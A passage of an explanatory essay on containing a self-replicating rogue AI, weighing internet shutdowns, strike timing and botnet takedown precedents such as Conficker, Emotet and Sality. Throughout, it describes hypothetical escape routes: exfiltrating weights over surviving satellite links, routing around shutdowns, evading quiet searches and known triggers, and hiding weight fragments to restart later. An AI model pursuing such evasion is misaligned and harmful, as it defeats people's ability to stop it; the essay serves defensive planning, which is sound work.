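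No national shutdown has been complete. A few satellite links still worked in Afghanistan, and afghandigest's *Internet and phone outage update* mentions reports of calls near the borders on Iranian and Tajik SIM cards. Egypt kept 6% of its routes, and Iran kept about 1% of its outside connections. Governments leave some connections up deliberately so that their own offices and banks can keep working.

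Authorities have responded by restricting satellite internet. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 shutdowns of it in seven countries in 2025, compared with four the year before. Most involved confiscating equipment, arresting owners or imposing new legal barriers. Iran made unauthorised use of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, a crime that can carry the death penalty if prosecutors treat it as spying. It also jammed the signal in January 2026. The threat of punishment might deter people, but it would not deter a rogue AI that had taken over somebody else's dish.

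The closest precedent for a rogue AI is a pair of cutoffs that Thailand ordered in 2025 against online scam centres across the border in Myanmar, because the targets had money, computers and a strong reason to stay connected. Thailand cut internet service, phone lines and electricity to the area. The scam centres switched to Starlink and their own generators. Their neighbours, who were living through a civil war, had no such backup, and the centres sold them power at a large markup.

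A rogue AI could copy itself out of a blacked-out country over one surviving link. Sending the 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade tests over a satellite connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would take about 13 hours. An open-weight model might not need to send its weights at all. If it broke into a machine outside the country, it could send a few lines of text that make the machine download the model from a public website.

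Throttling would hinder the transfer of model weights more than the sending of commands. At one megabit per second, the same 119 gigabytes would take 11 days to transfer, but copies could still exchange instructions or stolen passwords with each other or with an attacker directing them.

If officials kept a domestic network running during a shutdown, as Iran did, copies of the AI inside the country could use it to spread between data centers. Officials could cut domestic traffic as well. When Uganda shut down its internet in January 2026, traffic at the exchange where local networks connect fell from about 72 gigabits per second to one, according to Cloudflare. But the hospitals and banks that a domestic network is supposed to protect would then lose their connections.

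For these reasons, the 94% or 99% reductions in connectivity do not mean that the same share of an AI's copies would be stopped. A shutdown limits where copies can spread without stopping any of them, and a single link out of the country may be enough for the AI to start again elsewhere.

### Could anyone shut down the global internet?

If copies of a rogue AI had spread to many countries, a national shutdown would leave most of the copies connected. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States could shut down the whole internet at short notice without waiting for other governments to agree. He considers only the most extreme case, in which the AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide and is likely to cause a catastrophe soon. He examines three methods, which could be combined.

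| Target | Who controls it | What would have to be true | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | The largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States | The US government can take control of nearly all of them at once, and they can stop routing quickly | Build new routes through smaller and private networks |
| Domain names | 12 organisations that run the 13 root servers | The US government can shut down every root server at once, and stored copies of the directory are not enough to replace them | Use numerical addresses |
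| Physical connections | The owners of more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables | Almost every country agrees, and thousands of people disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites | Use private links, satellites and connections within countries |

The first method would repeat what Egypt did, on a global scale. The largest operators, called Tier 1 networks, carry traffic between all the others. If they all withdrew their routes at once, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. But no official list of them exists, and their monitoring systems would probably detect the change and might reverse it automatically. Vermeer also considers misusing the digital certificates that some networks use to check routes, but too few networks use them yet for this to work widely.

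Shutting down the domain name system might well hurt the defenders more than the AI. Root servers sit at the top of this system, which translates a website's name into a numerical address. They look like an easier target because only 12 organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But operators would have to shut down nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world, and other computers would go on using stored answers for a while. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. People would then find the internet almost unusable because they rely on names, while a program that had saved a list of addresses could carry on.

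Physical disconnection would be harder to get around. Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, and a few exchange points handle a large share of the rest. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. But Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown couldn't be done quickly enough to be useful, because large technology companies have private cables and countries' internal networks would still work.

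He concludes that all three methods could hinder a rogue AI, and might contain it for a time if their assumptions held, but that none would remove it. Defenders would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

Another option in the paper is to set off nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses could damage electronics. It might take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse. Data center buildings might shield the computers inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools built to hunt down the copies are relatively more promising, but none exist yet, and giving them enough freedom to succeed might make them hard to control.

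### Machines keep running offline

Egypt, Afghanistan and Iran shut down the internet to stop people from communicating. Without it, protesters may not know where to go and students can't attend online lessons. But a copy of the rogue AI in a data center would still have the electricity, cooling and weights it needs to run. It could keep working with the data it had and spread to other machines on the building's local network.

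An internet shutdown would disrupt some copies of a rogue AI. Copies that depended on instructions from elsewhere would have to wait, like the Egyptian members of the botnet. In a population like Guan and colleagues' worm, infected printers and cameras would be useless if they could no longer reach a GPU machine. Copies that paid for their hardware might also run out of money.

Defenders would lose many of their tools in a shutdown, though. The FBI deleted PlugX malware remotely, which it could not do with the internet off. Security teams could not distribute patches or compare logs. If phones failed too, as in Afghanistan, an investigator who found a copy of the AI might have to drive to the next data center to warn its staff.

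The shutdowns in these three countries are also a poor guide to the effects of disconnecting the places where a rogue AI would probably run. Only 23 million of Egypt's 80 million people used the internet in 2011, and none of the three countries is a major center for AI computing. Northern Virginia is far more important, both to a rogue AI and to everyone else. Vermeer cites an estimate that data centers in a single county there handled 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016. Nobody has deliberately disconnected a place like that, and the effects could be much worse than those of any recorded shutdown.

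Even a perfect shutdown would delay the AI's growth only for as long as it lasted. If the AI's population would otherwise double every two days, a shutdown as long as Afghanistan's would prevent one doubling, and one as long as Egypt's would prevent two and a half. If the population doubled every hour, a shutdown would help only if officials ordered it in the first few hours.

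## Is it better to strike at once or wait until every copy can be reached?

Defenders who have found only some copies of a rogue AI can stop those at once and look for the others afterwards. They can also leave the known copies running, search quietly for the rest and then strike them all on the same day. Or they can start with mild measures and escalate gradually. Police and security companies have used versions of all these approaches against botnets, which provides some evidence of how they turn out.

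### When does waiting pay?

If defenders strike at time t with coverage f(t), the number of surviving copies is

S(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d) × (1 − f(t)).

Waiting reduces the number of surviving copies only if the share that defenders cannot reach halves faster than the population doubles. Suppose there are 100 copies and the population doubles every two days. A strike today that reaches 70% of them leaves 30. If defenders instead search for ten days and can then reach 99%, the population has grown to 3,200 and the strike leaves 32. Waiting didn't help because the unreached share halved only once every 2.04 days, slightly slower than the population doubled.

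Searchers usually find the easiest copies to find first, so coverage rises quickly and then levels off. The coverage figures in the table are invented to show this pattern.

| Day of the strike | Coverage | Copies left if they double every 2 days | Copies left if they double every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 90% | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 96% | 16 | 5 |
| 6 | 98% | 16 | 3 |
| 8 | 98.7% | 21 | 2 |
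| 10 | 99% | 32 | 2 |

At the faster doubling rate, the best time to strike is between the fourth and sixth days, while at the slower rate defenders can search for at least eight days. If the population doubled every hour, no realistic search would keep up.

It makes sense to judge a strike by how many copies survive that day if defenders then hunt down the survivors one by one. If the copies double every two days, shrinking a population of 30 survivors would mean removing about nine on the first day, which a small team might manage. But if defenders do nothing more after an early strike, the 30 survivors grow to 960 by day 10, compared with 32 if they had waited. An early partial strike is therefore a poor choice for defenders who can't follow it up.

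Defenders could also strike twice. If the first strike does not make the survivors harder to find, the search continues as before, and a second strike on day 10 cuts the 960 copies to 32. This leaves as many copies as waiting would, but with far less harm along the way. By day 10, the 100 copies and their descendants would have run for a total of about 8,900 days if left alone, compared with about 2,700 for the 30 survivors and their descendants. If each copy did $10,000 of damage a day, waiting would cost an extra $63 million. It would also leave known victims unprotected.

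The case for a quiet search therefore depends on the first strike making the second less effective. Surviving copies might change their passwords, move to other hosts or stop contacting each other. If the second strike reached only 80% of them, 192 copies would be left, six times as many as after a single late strike.

A quiet search can also fail if the AI notices it. If there is a 5% chance that this happens just before the strike on day 10, and coverage then falls back to 70%, the average number of survivors rises from 32 to 78. The risk also grows with the number of people who know. If each hosting company has a 1% chance of leaking the plan, telling 50 of them creates a 39% chance of a leak. But hosting companies are often the only ones who can find the copies, so defenders can't raise coverage much without telling them.

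### Conficker's author adapted to each step

Conficker, the worm that was still on Egyptian computers during the 2011 shutdown, appeared in November 2008. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the patch. Within 15 hours, the number of infected machines probing one research institute's sensors rose from about 3,000 to 115,000 an hour. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes what happened next.

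Every day, the infected computers all generated the same list of 250 web domains and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of them to control the whole botnet. Researchers worked out how the worm produced its lists, so they could register the domains first. They pointed these domains at their own servers, which let them count the infected computers that contacted them.

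Microsoft, several security companies, academics and the registries that manage domains formed the Conficker Working Group to do this on a large scale. They announced it on 12 February 2009, 12 weeks after the outbreak. By then they had registered every domain on the lists for the next ten days. Four days later, researchers found a new version of the worm that could receive updates without contacting a domain. The next version, found soon afterwards, let infected computers pass updates directly to each other. From 1 April it would also generate 50,000 domains a day, spread across more than 100 registries. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) quotes researchers who called this version "a direct retort" to the blocking.

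The group had less than three weeks to recruit registries in over 100 countries. Most cooperated, but some refused to block a domain without a court order, and the worm produced a new list of domains every day. In mid-March the group overlooked two domains, which let more computers pick up the new version. Nearly a million eventually had it.

The group succeeded by its own main standard, because the author never regained control of most of the botnet. The only known use of the upgraded machines was to send spam and sell fake antivirus software. (The Rendon Group notes that publicity may also have scared the author off.) But the group failed to clean the infected computers. A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million still had the older versions.

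The Working Group had reason to fear a lapse. In late 2008, the spam botnet Srizbi lost its control servers, and the security company FireEye began registering the domains that the infected machines would try next. This worked for about two weeks, but then FireEye could no longer afford it and the criminals regained control of the botnet.

### Long preparation and a single strike

In several later cases, police prepared for years and then struck on a single day. Emotet was malware that criminals used to get into company networks. DW reports that investigators in eight countries worked on the case for two years. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced in January that the investigators had taken control of its infrastructure. They redirected the infected machines to police servers, which Europol described as a new approach, according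 to The Record. Emotet returned that November, after its operators used another botnet, Trickbot, to install it on new machines.

Operation Endgame is a series of such strikes against the malware that ransomware gangs use to break into computer systems. Fortune (2024) reports that the first, in May 2024, involved seven countries and took down more than 100 servers and 2,000 domains, with four arrests. A year later, investigators took down about 300 more servers. SecuringIndustry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* describes the targets as new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first strike. Riehle (2025), in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, lists Trickbot and Qakbot among them. A seven-country operation had already taken down Qakbot once, after it infected more than 700,000 computers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Qakbot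 Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

The strikes have continued. One in November 2025 involved more than 100 officers and removed over 1,025 servers (SC Media). By then DanaBot, a target that May, had resurfaced (TechRadar, *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*). In June 2026, investigators disabled 326 servers belonging to three malware services, including the password stealer StealC (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). In the latest strike, announced on 12 November, police in nine countries seized 235 servers (Otto, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, 2026). Of these, 102 were linked to StealC, less than five months after the June strike.

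Waiting worked best on 31 August 2026 against Sality, a botnet that dated from 2003. It had no central server to seize, because infected machines passed instructions to each other. Every 40 minutes, each machine checked whether the other machines on its contact list were still online. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the company, working with the FBI and others, used these checks to replace the real contacts with its own machines. CrowdStrike could not contact the many infected computers behind firewalls, so it waited for them to make contact. The operation cut off more than 15,000 machines from their operator.

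| Operation | Preparation | Who took part | What it reached | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, February 2009 | 12 weeks from the outbreak | Microsoft, security companies and eventually over 100 registries | The domains that controlled millions of machines | New versions within weeks |
| Emotet, January 2021 | 2 years | 8 countries | Its control infrastructure | The botnet, after 10 months |
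| Endgame, May 2024 | Joint work since 2022 | 7 countries | Over 100 servers | New variants and successor groups |
| Endgame, June 2026 | Continued from earlier phases | 8 countries | 326 servers | 102 StealC servers were in use by November |
| Sality, August 2026 | Work with Europol since 2017 | 4 countries, CrowdStrike and the nonprofit Shadowserver | Over 15,000 machines | Too early to tell |

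### What botnets leave out

Waiting to strike Sality carried unusually little risk. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) puts its peak at as many as a million machines, so the population had shrunk by the time of the strike. CrowdStrike estimates that its operator had stolen only about $150,000 through its main scheme. The operator also had no practical way to update the code that the machines used to find each other, so the weaknesses investigators found stayed open for years. A growing population of AI copies that could revise their methods would offer neither the shrinking numbers nor the lasting weaknesses.

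Police can also disable a botnet without touching most of the infected machines, because a few hundred servers may control hundreds of thousands of them. A copy of a rogue AI can keep working alone, so defenders would have to stop each one. Even a very successful botnet takedown is therefore poor evidence of what share of the copies defenders could reach.

The botnets that came back after takedowns were mostly rebuilt by people the police had not caught. Emotet's operators lost their servers but kept their skills and their contacts with other criminals. Sality's operator is still at large, and Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, says it isn't clear whether the botnet will be rebuilt. Each surviving copy of a rogue AI would be like an operator who had escaped arrest. It could rebuild the population by itself, and might need days rather than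 the ten months Emotet took.

These cases don't show that a quicker, less complete strike would have worked better. Srizbi's operators returned after two weeks, much sooner than Emotet's. The takedowns also protected people while they lasted, and the later ones recovered millions of stolen passwords. But the cases give little reason to hope that defenders who prepare long enough will need to strike only once.

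### Is graduated escalation a mistake?

Conficker is good evidence that gradual escalation helps the target adapt, as it can with bacteria. When defenders blocked a file that the first version downloaded, its author built the file into the second version. When they blocked 250 domains a day, the author moved to 50,000. Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) describes a similar problem with Gootloader, one of Endgame's latest targets, which stayed out of the Dutch police's reach for a long time because its operators kept developing their methods.

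Escalating in steps also tends to remove the copies on cooperative companies' machines first. By the time officials approve the strongest measure, the remaining copies may be the ones least vulnerable to it.

Mild measures give defenders information. Defenders against the Conficker worm learned how many computers were infected, and where, by registering domains. If defenders of a cloud region block one stolen password, they can see which machines try to use it afterwards. Mild measures also do less damage if the defenders are wrong. The Conficker Working Group took down a few legitimate websites by mistake and soon restored them. In many cases, the law allows nothing stronger until there is better evidence.

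Whether to begin with a mild step depends on how sure defenders are that the alarm is real. In the earlier example, a $5 billion cutoff would prevent a $50 billion loss. A mild step that took six hours and exposed 90% of false alarms would save an average of $4.5 billion when the alarm was false. When the alarm was real, a population that doubled every two days would grow by 9% during that time. If the damage grew in proportion, the delay would cost about $4.5 billion. Defenders should therefore try the mild step first unless they are more than about 50% sure the alarm is real.

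That calculation assumes the AI learns nothing from the mild step. If the step warned the AI and so halved the benefit of the later cutoff, defenders should skip the step once they were more than about 13% sure. The best mild measures are therefore ones the AI might not recognise as an attack. For example, a cloud provider could tell a suspicious customer that it had no more GPUs to rent, which is often true. If this stretched the doubling time from two days to four, a strike on day 10 with 99% coverage would leave about six copies instead of 32.

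### Two plans for responding

Researchers have begun to write plans for such an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene. For adversarial incidents, it recommends escalating the response in steps, with senior officials authorising each step. For accidental incidents, it recommends circuit breakers, automatic cutoffs like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Each approach has three classes of severity.

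| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: affects one data center at most | Watch more closely and isolate particular systems | Automatic kill switches and mandatory human approval |
| 1: restricts critical infrastructure | Cut networks and deny the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2: shuts down critical infrastructure widely | Switch off power and factories, accepting catastrophic harm | Shutdowns in several countries together |

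The plan prescribes step-by-step escalation against adversarial AI, which would include a self-replicating rogue AI, but such an opponent can learn from each step. Gruetzemacher borrows the ladder from nuclear strategy, where each step is partly a signal that gives the other side a chance to back down. In the plan, the ladder serves mainly to keep the response proportionate and to settle who may approve it. Those are good reasons for a ladder, but they don't require defenders to start at the bottom. The plan describes a short "self-exfiltration window" when a capable AI has just escaped and still depends on machines that people can identify. Starting higher, at Class 1, might be safer in that window.

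Gruetzemacher also suggests that the threshold for a measure should be roughly the damage the measure itself would do. If officials counted only damage already done, they would act far too late against a growing population. If 100 copies each did $10,000 of damage a day and their number doubled every two days, total damage would reach $5 billion after about three weeks. By then there would be more than 170,000 copies, assuming they had found enough hardware. Officials should compare the damage a cutoff would do with the damage they expect it to prevent. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher does refer to the threat as well as past damage.

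The plan is more convincing on what should follow a strike. Officials should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because if they lift it early, any surviving copies can spread again. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that has hidden pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once the restrictions end. Nobody has seen this happen, and a model split up this way would run very slowly. But if officials took the possibility seriously, they might have to keep a cutoff going for much longer than the strike required, which would do much more harm.

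Gruetzemacher acknowledges leaving out detection, verification and international coordination, and says that the line between the classes is blurred. On the first day, an official would have to decide whether an incident was adversarial or accidental to know which column of the table to use.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on preparation in their RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They want governments to strengthen security around model weights and the techniques developers use to build models. They also want governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. Better protected weights would make it harder for a closed model to copy itself, but would do nothing about open-weight models. For closed models, this protection would help more than any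 improvement in the timing of a strike.

### What could defenders arrange in advance?

Contacts are probably the easiest thing to prepare. When ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, tried to reach the registries about Conficker, some of its contact details were wrong and others led to people with no authority to act. Afterwards it created a fast procedure for registries to request exemptions from their contracts in an emergency. A similar arrangement with hosting companies could save days. In the earlier four-host example, the German company removed its copies after seven days, by which time ten copies had become 113. If a standing contact had reduced the delay to one day, there would have been 14.

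International bodies could also prepare. Chatham House recommends ready-made protocols that an organisation can activate without waiting for governments to agree, and suggests that a UN office could develop them for cross-border AI incidents. At the national level, China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

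Agreeing on triggers in advance would let people argue about what evidence is enough before an emergency instead of during it. Companies might agree, for example, to act within an hour if two independent teams confirmed that the same unauthorised model was running on machines with three different owners. Such a rule would extend the idea behind OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule to machines that belong to other people, but would require much stronger evidence. A rogue AI that knew the trigger could try to avoid setting it off, but it would then have to spread more slowly or use a different model in each place.

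The action a trigger sets off should be easy to undo, so that defenders can act on weaker evidence. A provider could save the contents of a suspect machine, disconnect it and restore it automatically after three days unless someone renewed the hold. Providers would have to test the recovery process beforehand, since Railway needed about eight hours to recover from a suspension that Google reversed in minutes. This approach doesn't work for large infrastructure, because a national power cut would do harm even if it ended soon.

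Defenders also need funding. FireEye lost control of the Srizbi botnet because it was paying for the domains itself, and many of Conficker's defenders worked nights and weekends alongside other jobs. Clearing a population of AI copies might take months, and volunteers may be unable to handle a second emergency during that time.

Planning in advance wouldn't remove every limit. Standing contacts don't help when a host refuses to answer, and an agreed trigger for action doesn't help reach copies that nobody has found. Secrecy would also still conflict with coverage, because reaching more copies usually means telling more people about the plan. By March 2009 the Conficker group's mailing list had at least 300 members, and some of them worried that the worm's author was reading it.

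Drills could replace some of the guesses about coverage with measurements. Cloud companies could let a test team start a harmless program in a few hundred accounts, then record what share the defenders had found and suspended after an hour, a day and a week. They could use those figures to work out how long a search is worth continuing for any assumed doubling time. The results would probably be too optimistic, because a rogue AI might do more to stay hidden than the test program would.
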